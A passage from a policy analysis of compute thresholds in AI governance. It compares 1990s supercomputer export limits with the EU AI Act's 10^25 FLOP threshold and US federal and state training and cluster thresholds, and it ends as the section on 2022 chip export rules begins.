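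The range was also closing. Goodman and colleagues expected the lower bound to reach 7,500 by late 1996 or 1997 and to pass 16,000 before 2000. On those forecasts, the research uses would fall out of the range within two years and the operational ones by the end of the decade, unless new uses appeared that needed faster machines. They recommended recalculating both bounds at least once a year. In a second study, *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy* (1998), Goodman, Wolcott and Patrick Homer found the controls still viable but much weaker. They had trouble finding any use that was extremely important, within reach of a country of concern, and dependent on a computer that the government could still control.

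In a 1998 review, GAO doubted the lower bound because it found no data behind the claim that computers of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS were uncontrollable. It also called the criteria for controllability vague. For example, the number of units at which tracking becomes difficult could be anywhere from 200 to several thousand. GAO found few foreign suppliers. American companies dominated the market, their main rivals were three Japanese firms, and the best confirmed Chinese machines reached about 2,500 MTOPS.

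The Commerce Department replied that foreign availability was a Cold War idea that made little sense in open markets. GAO was asking whether China could buy a comparable computer from a non-American seller, while Commerce and Goodman's Stanford team were concerned with American computers that reached China through resellers. The Stanford team had the better question, since a buyer doesn't care where a smuggled computer was made, but GAO was right that the team had not measured how many computers reached China this way. The government had little chance of finding out by inspection, because China decided when American officials could check on exported computers. In January 2002, more than 700 checks were outstanding.

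### The missing security analysis

The upper bound had even less evidence behind it. Goodman and colleagues had looked only at American military uses, because the government did not systematically collect information on how other countries used fast computers. The Defense Department made no threat assessment before the 1996 increase. Two and a half years after the decision, an Energy Department study of nuclear weapons concluded that faster computers would help China most, especially if a treaty banned nuclear tests. It also judged that India and Pakistan might make better use of machines of 1,000 to 4,000 MTOPS after their tests of May 1998. Those speeds were mostly below the civilian limit that the government had already relaxed.

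Later reports to Congress were also incomplete. The president's report of August 2000 mentioned 22 military uses, whereas the 1998 study had listed 172 that ran on computers of up to 28,000 MTOPS. Forty-seven of those 172 uses needed between 20,000 and 28,000 MTOPS, a range that the new limit no longer restricted.

The increase to 190,000 MTOPS had the weakest justification. The president's report predicted that servers with 32 of Intel's Itanium processors would be widely available in early 2002, and named ten companies as makers. GAO asked all ten and found that only Unisys was producing such a server. Commerce had taken the prediction from the industry without checking it independently. Demand was also small. In 2001, Commerce received 16 licence applications for computers of 85,000 MTOPS or more, and approved 15.

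The limits also depended heavily on the choice of reference machine. The limit of 28,000 MTOPS was based on an eight-processor computer of 26,000 MTOPS, or 3,250 per processor. The limit of 190,000 was based on a 32-processor server, or about 5,900 per processor. Faster processors account for less than a doubling, and the rest of the sevenfold increase comes from using a reference machine with four times as many processors.

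Defense officials told GAO that they had chosen 190,000 based on the market and what the government could control, not on military uses. By the department's figures, computers at or below that speed met 98% of its military computing needs, so on the Goodman test the limit protected very little. The State Department admitted gaps in the president's report but maintained that controls could no longer work because buyers could link slower machines. GAO replied by citing a Defense Department analysis which found that clusters were not equal to a single fast computer, although GAO itself had called the controls ineffective in 2000 because of clusters. Both positions could be true if clusters were good enough for some military work but not the rest. The president's report did not identify which work clusters could do, as a security analysis would have needed to.

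### Adjusted peak performance

By 2002, industry and government experts considered MTOPS out of date. The members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, the group of exporting countries that succeeded CoCom, did not agree on a formula to replace it until December 2005. The United States adopted the new formula on 24 April 2006 in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006).

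The new score, adjusted peak performance, is measured in weighted teraflops (trillions of floating-point operations per second) and counts only operations on numbers of 64 bits or more. The formula multiplies the speed of a vector processor, a kind designed for scientific supercomputers, by 0.9, and that of an ordinary processor by 0.3. A machine full of mass-market processors therefore scores a third as much as a vector machine with the same raw speed. This moved the limit away from office servers without another increase in the number. The argument over security continued, and *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (GAO, 2006) found that the case for the new threshold again fell short of the 1998 act's requirements. The formula also suited AI chips poorly, because they mostly operate on shorter numbers.

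### How far the comparison with AI chips goes

If AI chips follow the same course, a fixed limit will look too low within a few years, exporters will press for a higher one, and officials will base it on what is already on sale. The supercomputer record also suggests that a slow legal procedure doesn't keep a limit strict for long. The procedure delayed the changes of 1999 and 2000 by months, and much larger changes followed.

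Clusters are a bigger problem for export limits on AI chips than they were for limits on supercomputers. In 2000, linking machines was an awkward substitute for buying a supercomputer, but AI developers link chips routinely, with software made for the purpose. A buyer who can get enough chips below the limit therefore gives up less by using them, though the extra chips cost money and use power.

AI chips have fewer suppliers, which should make a limit easier to enforce. But the MTOPS limits failed even though American computer makers had few foreign competitors in 1998. They failed largely because the same processors went into ordinary business computers, which resellers sold all over the world. The most powerful AI chips go mainly to data centres, which are harder to hide than desktop computers. However, manufacturers ship millions of AI chips a year, far more than the number at which Goodman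 and colleagues thought tracking became difficult.

The comparison with AI is weakest on the upper bound. Many military uses of the 1990s, such as designing a particular kind of aircraft, needed a roughly fixed amount of computing, which ordinary machines eventually supplied. The computation used to train the largest AI models has instead grown much faster than chips have improved. While that continues, some important use will need more than older chips can easily provide, and a gap can remain between the two bounds even as both rise. This helps only a government that wants to slow a rival's most advanced models. A government concerned about one particular ability, such as helping to design a weapon, is in much the same position as the officials of the 1990s. Once a model has that ability, better algorithms and faster chips make it cheaper to reproduce each year, until chips below the limit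 are enough.

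## The EU's training threshold of 10^25 operations

The limits of the 1990s applied to a computer's speed, whereas the European Union's AI Act counts the total operations used to train a model. A company takes on extra legal duties if it trains a general-purpose AI model, one that can do many kinds of task, with more than 10^25 operations (FLOP). New chips only make that total easier to reach, but better algorithms and more computation after training make models below the threshold more capable.

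### What Article 51 presumes

Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" and counts as a model with systemic risk. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, lists the duties that follow. The provider, the company that puts the model on the market, must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model crossing the threshold or of learning that it will. The provider must also test the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and guard against cyberattacks.

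Besides the main training run, the total includes the computation used for synthetic training data and for fine-tuning, which is further training on selected examples, according to a recital in the Act's explanatory preamble. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, an earlier paper with the same main title, Heim and Koessler (2024) thought it pointless to count fine-tuning because it usually added about 1% to the total. That objection is weaker now. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that the Chinese company DeepSeek spent about 20% of the computation for its R1 model on training after the main run.

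Article 52 allows a provider to rebut the presumption by submitting arguments, along with its notification, that the model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. If the Commission finds the arguments too weak, the model's status and the provider's duties remain in place. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025), a legal analysis, argues that high-impact capabilities are necessary for the classification but that a model must also pose systemic risk, which the Act defines separately. On that reading, a provider could admit that its model is among the most capable and still argue that it is not dangerous on a large scale.

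The Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as having systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) proposes this for ESM3, a biology model that can design proteins. Its developers trained it with about 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the threshold.

### A power the Commission has not used

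Article 51 also requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary "to reflect the state of the art". The Commission does this by delegated act, a measure it adopts itself. The European Parliament or the member states' governments can block the act within three months, or six if they extend the period, but neither has to vote in favour. This procedure is lighter than the report and 180-day wait that slowed changes to the American supercomputer limits.

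The threshold has nevertheless not changed. In July 2025, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that France and Germany wanted a higher number to ease the burden on their own companies. Experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision, as well as a rebuttal mechanism, presumably one more usable than Article 52's. The Commission promised to brief governments that September. According to *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026), an internal note listed a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for 2026. But *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that by April the Commission still had not committed to a change.

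The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which took effect on 27 July, amended dozens of provisions of the AI Act but left Article 51 unchanged. A week later, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026), the Commission gained the power to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. On 10 September, Ansari's *Beyond Training* (2026) still listed 10^25 FLOP as the threshold in force, and no amending act seems to have appeared since.

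### How many chips it takes

A developer would need about 2,900 H100 chips to reach 10^25 FLOP in 100 days, if the chips averaged 40% of their top 16-bit speed. Each chip would perform about 3.4 × 10^21 operations in that time (989 trillion per second × 0.4 × 8.64 million seconds).

| Chip | Release year | Chips needed for 100 days | Chip-hours, millions |
|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 2017 | 23,000 | 56 |
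| A100 | 2020 | 9,300 | 22 |
| H100 | 2022 | 2,900 | 7.0 |
| B200 | 2024 | 1,200–1,300 | 2.8–3.1 |
| Rubin | 2026 | 720 | 1.7 |

The B200 row is a range because the version on a board with an Nvidia central processor is slightly faster than the standard one.

Training at lower precision further reduces the number of chips needed. The export score, TPP, gives a 16-bit operation twice the weight of an 8-bit one, but the AI Act counts them equally. If a developer could do all the training in 8-bit arithmetic and still keep the chips 40% busy, about 165 Rubin chips would be enough. This estimate is optimistic because developers usually keep some steps at higher precision, and faster arithmetic leaves chips waiting longer for data.

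Erben and colleagues describe two ways to count training computation, one of which ignores the hardware. It uses the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside a model) and the amount of training data. For most language models, the total is about six operations per parameter for each token of training data. Meta's Llama 3.1 has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives 3.8 × 10^25 operations. If Meta had used A100s instead of H100s, the same software and data would have produced much the same model and the same total.

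### What it costs

At the rents Silicon Data reported on 17 December 2025, the run in the table would have cost about $15 million on H100s and $30 million on A100s, even though H100s cost more per hour ($2.10, compared with $1.35 for A100s).

Costs have not fallen steadily, though. SemiAnalysis' price range for one-year H100 contracts implies a cost of $19–23 million in the second half of 2023, $10–14 million in October 2025 and $14–19 million in March 2026. At the $10 to $12 an hour that SpaceX charged for small groups of Blackwell chips in November 2026, the cost would be roughly $28–37 million, although a customer renting more than a thousand chips would surely pay less per chip. Scarcity can still cancel much of the saving from a new generation of chips, at least for a while.

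These figures cover only the rent for a single successful run and exclude staff, data and failed experiments. They are consistent with the little that developers have disclosed. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet with 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, and quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying it cost "a few $10M's". At SemiAnalysis' contract prices for spring 2024, that much computation would have cost $55–63 million.

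More firms can therefore reach the threshold than in 2023, partly because rents are lower and partly because there are far more chips. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. A company that could not have found 9,300 A100s in one place in 2022 now has a much better chance of finding 2,900 H100s, or half as many Blackwell chips. Older chips that still work add to this supply.

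### How many models are above the threshold

In mid-2025, Epoch AI counted 33 models at or above 10^25 FLOP and could not rule out another 22. Based on a rough dating by release or announcement, four of the 33 had appeared by the end of 2023 and about 21 by the end of 2024.

The count is uncertain because few developers publish their training computation. Where they didn't, Epoch AI often inferred it from a model's scores on standard tests. When Epoch AI tested this method on models whose training computation it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. It included eight of the 33 models without giving a figure, based on their performance and their developers' resources.

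The total has surely risen since then. In April 2026 Bertuzzi wrote that tens of models would probably cross the threshold in the coming months. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts 165 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. The Commission's evaluation unit had 36 staff when its enforcement powers began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), about one for each model on Epoch AI's mid-2025 list.

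### Better algorithms

The growing count is a reason to raise the threshold, but algorithmic progress is a reason to lower it, because developers need less computation each year to reach a given level of ability. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose their power to restrain advanced AI, cites estimates that the computation needed falls by a factor of 3 to 60 a year.

A gap that wide makes a large difference after a few years. The table shows how much computation it would take, three years later, to match the ability of a model that took 10^25 FLOP to train.

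| Yearly reduction | FLOP needed after three years | Hardware, at 40% of top speed |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 3.7 × 10^23 | about 110 H100s for 100 days |
| 10-fold | 10^22 | three H100s for 100 days |
| 60-fold | 4.6 × 10^19 | one H100 for 32 hours |

The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. The threefold estimate, by Ho and colleagues in 2024, covers 2012 to 2023 and only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large body of text. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) covers 2023 to 2025 and includes later training. It also measures how little computation developers need to match an ability that some model already has. Developers who are catching up have an advantage because they can train their models on the leading model's answers, a technique called distillation. Epoch AI's *The least understood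 driver of AI progress* gives the example of DistilBERT, a small language model that kept 97% of its teacher model's abilities with 3% of the training computation. Such comparisons usually leave out the computation used to train the teacher.

The estimate also depends heavily on the choice of average. For each level of ability, MIRI's researcher drew a line through the models that had reached it with the least computation so far, and measured how fast the line fell. The median slope is a 16-fold reduction in the computation needed each year, while an average with subjective weights is 60-fold. Because the same data produce both figures, 60 is a weak basis for policy. The researcher forecast a 20-fold reduction for the following year, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between 2 and 200.

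Each line also rests on few models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) put many tests on a common scale to compare models over longer periods, but its direct observations of yearly improvement still ranged from 2-fold to 400-fold, with a central estimate of 10-fold. Epoch AI describes an extreme case in which GPT-5, released a month after Grok 4, matched it with about a fifth of the training computation, which taken literally is a 244-million-fold improvement a year.

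A more basic objection is that the gains may depend on the size of the training run. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared modern language models with LSTMs, an older design. The modern design was 6 times as efficient at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. Extrapolating to 10^23 FLOP gave a factor of more than 20,000, most of it from two innovations. The experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, so the extrapolation covers five orders of magnitude and could be badly wrong. If the pattern holds, however, developers with little computation have gained less from better algorithms than the yearly averages suggest, and the hardware requirements in the table's lower rows are too low.

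The best guess in Epoch AI's article is a tenfold reduction a year, with a likely range of 2 to 50 times. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives 2 to 6 times. Even the low estimates mean that a model just under the threshold today is much more capable than the models just under it in 2023, though the size of the difference depends on the estimate.

### Computation after training

A developer can also improve a finished model by letting it compute for longer on each question, for example to reason step by step or to try many answers and pick the best. The AI Act's total doesn't include this computation because it happens when people use the model. Ansari's *Beyond Training* notes that the American and British regimes also leave it out, and suggests that an ability that would otherwise need 10^26 FLOP of training might need only 10^24 if the model computes more when it answers.

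That hundredfold saving is an illustration, and the measured gains are smaller. Epoch AI puts the gain from early reasoning models at roughly tenfold on science and mathematics tests. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements after pre-training have the same effect as using 5 to 20 times as much training computation, though part of this comes from fine-tuning, which the Act counts. A tenfold gain would still let a model trained with 10^24 FLOP match, on some tasks, a model trained with 10^25 FLOP that answers without such reasoning.

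New hardware therefore indirectly changes what the threshold means. Faster chips make long answers cheaper, so a model below the threshold can do more for the same money. This effect may be growing faster than arithmetic speed. *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold.

Lowering the threshold is a clumsy response to this. The extra computation depends on the user's budget and can change from day to day, while the training total stays the same. A threshold low enough to cover every model that might become dangerous with enough computing time would also cover many models that nobody will ever run that way.

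### Which way to move the number

Article 51 names algorithmic improvements and hardware efficiency together as reasons to amend the threshold, but the first is a reason to lower it and the second a reason to raise it. If the threshold is meant to identify the most advanced models, it has to rise with the largest training runs, which have grown about fivefold a year according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. If it is meant to catch every model with a given ability, it has to fall, by a factor of three a year on the lower estimates. After three years, the threshold would be 125 times its original level under the first rule and 1/27 of that level under the second.

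The Act's wording supports raising the threshold. It defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models, so the standard rises as those models improve, while the threshold stays fixed. The 2023 version of GPT-4, which Epoch AI estimates took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train, is over the threshold but no longer close to the most advanced models.

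Lowering the threshold also has a practical limit. *The Closing Window* warns that governments could not police training if a single consumer graphics chip were enough to produce a catastrophically dangerous model. Long before that, a falling threshold would cover universities and small companies, which the drafters wanted to leave alone.

### Hooker's objection and the first-filter reply

The computer scientist Sara Hooker argued in 2024 that fixed thresholds are a mistake from the start. According to Ansari, Hooker considers them shortsighted because they ignore improvements developers can make after training, and because more training computation doesn't reliably mean more risk. An example from Epoch AI fits this argument, although it concerns ability and not risk. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b does much better than GPT-3 on a broad test of knowledge, although both took about the same computation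 to train.

Heim and Koessler accept that training computation is a crude measure of capability and an even cruder one of risk. Like *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, they defend it only as a first filter and leave the choice of safeguards to later tests. Besides the early estimate and the relief for small developers, they point out that training computation is easy to calculate and that outsiders such as cloud companies can check it. They add that a developer gains little by staying below a threshold to evade it, since less computation generally produces a weaker model.

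The two sides disagree less than it seems. Hooker's evidence shows that a threshold makes mistakes, and Heim and Koessler reply that this is acceptable in an initial filter if a later check corrects them. Their reply depends on how well that later check works. Under the AI Act, the Commission can individually classify models that the threshold wrongly leaves out, and providers can rebut the presumption for models it wrongly includes. Both processes take staff time, and the more mistakes the threshold makes, the more cases a small unit has to handle.

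Two of Heim and Koessler's claims have also weakened since 2024. They expected the relationship between computation and risk to shift gradually, which is easier to believe when the yearly improvement is threefold than when it is tenfold. Staying under the threshold still reduces a model's ability, but by less now that developers can use distillation and longer reasoning.

The Act also attaches more duties to its threshold than Heim and Koessler's argument supports. They want a threshold to trigger notification and testing, and any precautionary safeguards to be removable if they prove unnecessary. Under the Act, a provider that crosses 10^25 FLOP takes on the full set of duties at once, including reducing risks and securing the model, and its main way to avoid them is the "exceptional" rebuttal.

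### A higher number, a moving one or tests

Erben and colleagues recommend raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP, the level in the United States' 2023 order, since revoked, and reviewing it twice a year. They think it should cover only the 10 to 20 most advanced models. Heim is also a co-author of their study, so it is not an independent endorsement of the first-filter view. Erben and colleagues also suggest a moving threshold, such as one tenth of the compute used in the largest known training run. In mid-2025 the largest run on Epoch AI's list was Grok-3's, at 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP. The table applies each option to that list.

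| Threshold | Models above it by Epoch AI's estimates | If all eight models without a figure were also above it |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 33, including the eight | 33 |
| One tenth of the largest run, 4.6 × 10^25 FLOP | 6 | 14 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 2 | 10 |

In mid-2025, a threshold of 10^26 FLOP would probably have covered too few models to meet the study's aim, and the moving threshold would have come closer to it. Both would have exempted the French developer Mistral, whose two models on the list are at 1.1 and 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP.

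A higher fixed threshold would soon be outdated too. At fivefold growth a year, the largest training runs grow tenfold in about 17 months. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts 165 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028 and 81 above 10^26, so raising the threshold tenfold would only roughly halve the number of models covered. Epoch AI separately projects more than 200 models above 10^26 by 2030. The Commission would need to raise the threshold every year or two, and it has not yet raised it.

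A moving threshold would avoid that, but developers keep their compute totals secret, and a single outlier can shift the threshold. Without Grok-3, the largest run on Epoch AI's list would have been Claude Opus 4, at a speculative 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP, and the threshold would have been two thirds lower. Erben and colleagues suggest using the trend across several leading models, which would be steadier. A published schedule based on that trend would also let developers know before training whether the duties will apply.

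The more serious objection is that a moving threshold stops covering older models because newer ones are bigger, whether or not the older ones have become safe. Erben and colleagues answer that society adapts, and that other AI systems can help defend against an ability that was once dangerous. This is plausible for some risks, such as software flaws that defenders can patch, but less convincing for help with biological weapons, which can stay dangerous however common it becomes.

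Capability tests address this problem directly because they measure what a model can do. But they require a trained model, whereas Erben and colleagues estimate that a developer knows the total number of operations its training will use a few weeks before the main run begins. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) also argues against using tests as the main threshold because they can't account for every risk an advanced system might pose. A model can pass a test even if it has the abilities the testers were looking for, because they may have failed to find them.

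The strongest arrangement would require developers to notify the Commission of any model above a fixed computation threshold near the present one, so that the Commission knows which models exist. The more demanding duties would apply only to models above a moving threshold and to smaller models that do well enough on tests of dangerous abilities. The Commission could not make this change by delegated act, because Article 51 lets it change the thresholds and add benchmarks but not separate notification from the other duties. If it raises the present threshold to relieve developers, it also loses automatic notice of every model between the old threshold and the new one.

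## US thresholds for training runs and computing clusters

The US government was the first to put a training threshold into force, according to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 set it at 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold, and added a cluster threshold of 10^20 operations per second. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. California and New York have since written the 10^26 training threshold into law, with a revenue test and a yearly review, but neither state adopted the cluster threshold.

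### What the order required

The order, printed in the Federal Register (2023), required the Commerce Department to collect two kinds of report. A company developing a model trained with more than 10^26 operations had to describe its training plans, its protection against theft and the results of its safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23. Anyone who owned or acquired a large computing cluster had to report its location and computing power.

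A cluster counted only if its machines were in a single data centre and connected, directly or through other machines, by a network faster than 100 gigabits per second. AI training needs a fast network because the chips constantly exchange results, so the speed requirement presumably excluded ordinary server farms. Because the machines also had to be in one data centre, an owner could divide a cluster between two sites and report neither.

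Both figures applied only until Commerce defined its own technical conditions, which it had to update regularly. Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024) described 10^26 as a threshold meant to rise over time, so that it would cover only a few frontier systems. The order was revoked before this could be tested. No model on the market had crossed 10^26 when Biden signed the order, according to the Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026). The first to do so, Grok 3, came out in February 2025, a month after the revocation.

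### How many chips reach 10^20 operations per second

The H100 was Nvidia's leading chip when Biden signed the order. At dense 16-bit speed, a cluster needed about 101,000 H100s to reach the threshold (10^20 operations per second divided by 989 trillion per chip). The table gives the equivalent for other generations. Its last column shows the power drawn by the chips alone, based on the 16-bit count.

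| Chip | Chips needed at 16 bits | Chips needed at 8 bits | Power at 16 bits, megawatts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 320,000 | 160,000 | 128 |
| H100 | 101,000 | 51,000 | 71 |
| B200 | 44,000 | 22,000 | about 53 |
| Rubin | 25,000 | 5,700 | 45 |

The B200 row is for the standard version. A cluster of the slightly faster version would need about 40,000 chips at 16 bits.

The 8-bit column matters because the order did not specify a precision. DatacenterDynamics reported the same week that companies could not tell whether to count 64-bit, 32-bit, 16-bit or 8-bit operations. It said 16-bit was most likely, since AI companies usually report their performance that way. But the order's wording, "integer or floating-point operations", fits 8-bit arithmetic just as well. The owner of 60,000 H100s could have concluded in good faith that the cluster was 40% below the threshold, using the 16-bit figure,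 or almost 20% above it, using the 8-bit figure.

The choice of precision also matters more with newer chips, as the Rubin row shows. The planned Japanese site mentioned earlier, with 27,500 Rubin chips, would exceed the threshold of 10^20 operations per second even at 16 bits. If the 50,000 H200s whose lease Anthropic decided not to renew were all in one data centre, they would reach half the threshold at 16 bits and 99% of it at 8 bits.

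The power needed by a cluster at the threshold falls more slowly than the number of chips, because each newer chip draws more power. At 16-bit precision, a Rubin cluster at the threshold needs almost two thirds as much power as an H100 cluster, so it would be nearly as hard to hide. At 8-bit precision, it needs only about 10 megawatts.

### Why a speed limit ages differently from a total

Suppose a data centre has 45,000 H100s, less than half the number needed to reach the cluster threshold at 16 bits. Because that threshold measures speed, the cluster would cross it if the owner replaced each H100 with a B200, even though it would have no more chips than before and might be doing the same work. The threshold for training runs measures total computation, which is the same whichever chips do the work. Faster chips make a given total cheaper to reach, but a developer still has to choose a larger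 training run to cross the threshold.

The number of clusters above a fixed speed also grows with the supply of chips. Epoch AI found that the computing power of the chips sold has grown 2.5-fold a year in recent years. If that continues, one year's sales could fill about 16 times as many clusters at the threshold as sales three years earlier. The same applies to draft treaties that cap the speed of clusters.

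Whether the cluster threshold needs to rise as chips get faster depends on what the government wants to know. A cluster at the threshold that averages 40% of its top speed performs 10^26 operations in 29 days, whatever chips it contains. If the purpose is to find every site that could complete a training run of that size in a month, the threshold is still right, and more sites now meet it. If the purpose is to find the few largest sites, the threshold has to rise with each generation of chips. To keep matching roughly 100,000 of Nvidia's newest chips, it would have to be 4 × 10^20 operations per second for Rubin at 16 bits.

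A speed threshold also misses slower clusters that run for longer. Another part of the order would have made American cloud companies report foreign customers who trained a model using more than 10^26 operations, but only if the cluster exceeded the speed threshold. A customer who rented a cluster half as fast as the threshold could have finished the same training run in 58 days, and the cloud company would not have had to report it.

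Resale can also leave chips unreported. If the owner of 110,000 H100s sold them in equal lots to five buyers with no other chips, none of the buyers would have a cluster large enough to report, although the chips' total computing power would be unchanged. Over time, a cluster threshold therefore tends to cover more new hardware but to miss old hardware that is resold in smaller lots.

### What the state laws count

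California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026, with some provisions following a year later, according to the National Law Review. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and the amendments aligned it with California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

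Both laws define a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) counts computation from the original training run and from any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or other material modification. A model released at 9 × 10^25 operations could therefore cross the threshold with further training a year later. A small company that fine-tunes someone else's frontier model seems to fall outside the law, because a frontier developer must itself have used, or intend to use, that much computation.

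Every frontier developer in California must publish basic facts about a new model and report serious safety incidents. A developer is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Large frontier developers must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and give the state summaries of their risk assessments for models they use internally. The amended New York bill, published by the New York State Senate, has the same revenue threshold.

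New York originally planned two other tests, which the amendments removed. According to JD Supra, a developer would have counted as large if it had spent more than $100 million in total on computation for frontier models, and the law would also have covered distilled models that cost more than $5 million in computation.

The $100 million test would have aged badly because it depended on the price of computing. At December 2025 rental prices for H100s, a training run of 10^26 operations would have cost about $150 million, which is above the threshold. If rents had then halved, the same run would have cost about $75 million and fallen below it. The provision on distilled models was more useful because it covered developers who reach high ability with little computation of their own. Neither state's law now covers them.

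Other lawmakers have adopted the same threshold. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that California, New York and Illinois have all enacted frontier AI laws, and the Center for Data Innovation notes that Illinois and a draft federal bill use California's definition. The level is still disputed in Washington. In October 2026 the investor David Sacks objected to another draft bill, saying its threshold of 10^25 would eventually cover much smaller start-ups, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026).

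### What the revenue test leaves out

California's legislators wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. While debating SB 53, they raised its revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million to address opponents' concerns, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025).

Under the state laws, the test leaves a small company with only the lighter duties if it crosses the threshold because computing has become cheaper. This eases a problem raised by the Center for Data Innovation, which cites Epoch AI's projection of about 30 models above 10^26 operations by 2027. The Center complains that a rule meant for a handful of systems will impose audits and paperwork on developers whose models pose no catastrophic risk.

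However, revenue is a poor guide to how advanced a company's models are. The $500 million can come from any business, so a bank or carmaker that trained one model above the threshold would take on the full duties even if the model were years behind the best. A start-up with the best model but little revenue would escape them, even with billions from investors. The test also lags behind fast-growing companies, since one that first passes $500 million in 2027 doesn't count as large until 2028.

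The revenue test can only narrow the group that the training threshold has already selected, so it has no effect on models below 10^26 operations. Those models will become more capable as algorithms improve, and a company can release one without duties under SB 53, whatever its revenue. The legislators acknowledged in the law's findings that models from smaller companies or from behind the frontier may pose catastrophic risks in future, and that more legislation may then be necessary.

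### Who can change the number

The mechanism for updating the definition has weakened since 2023. The table includes SB 1047, an earlier California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024.

| Measure | Who reviews the definition | How often | Can the reviewer change it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | Commerce Secretary | Regularly, as needed | Yes |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Government Operations Agency | Yearly, from 2027 | Yes, if a board approves |
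| SB 53 | Department of Technology | Yearly, from 2027 | No |
| RAISE Act, as amended | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Yearly, from 2028 | Apparently not |

SB 53 originally let California's Attorney General change by regulation which developers it covered. According to a California Legislature bill analysis, lawmakers replaced this power with a yearly report to the Legislature. New York's office can write rules to implement the RAISE Act and may add reporting requirements, but the text does not mention changing the 10^26 threshold. The office's yearly report need only include recommended updates to the law "if any".

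California's Department of Technology must submit its first report by 1 January 2027 and has an online form for comments on the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer. Under the law, the department must keep the definition of frontier model focused on models at the frontier of AI development, which suggests raising the threshold as training runs grow. It must also consider whether developers can tell in advance if the law will apply to them, and whether outsiders can check this. Both favour a computation threshold over capability tests, which require a trained model.

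If the Legislature acts on the department's recommendation in 2027, the change will normally apply from 2028, because California bills usually take effect the following January (Moses, 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*). If the largest training runs keep growing fivefold a year, they will by then be about five times as large as when the department made its recommendation.

The Center for Data Innovation contrasts California's yearly reassessment with the European Commission's power to amend its threshold directly. The Commission has not used that power, so having it is not enough either. California's department must at least reassess its threshold by a fixed date each year. SB 1047 would have combined such a deadline with the power to change the threshold, which makes it the best of the four designs for a threshold that goes out of date.

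California may instead extend some duties to companies below the threshold. On 18 November, Governor Newsom released recommendations for independent testing, emergency shutdown powers and baseline safety standards that all AI companies would have to follow, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). If the Legislature adopts such standards, a small model that has become dangerous through better algorithms would be subject to oversight even if its developer used fewer than 10^26 operations.

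## The 2022 and 2023 US export rules for AI chips

The US export rules for AI chips apply to hardware before anyone trains a model on it. In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) set the main limit for sales to China at a performance score of 4,800, just below that of Nvidia's A100. The limit has not changed, but the newest chip now scores about 29 times the limit, and some server processors and gaming cards also exceed it.

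### The October 2022 test

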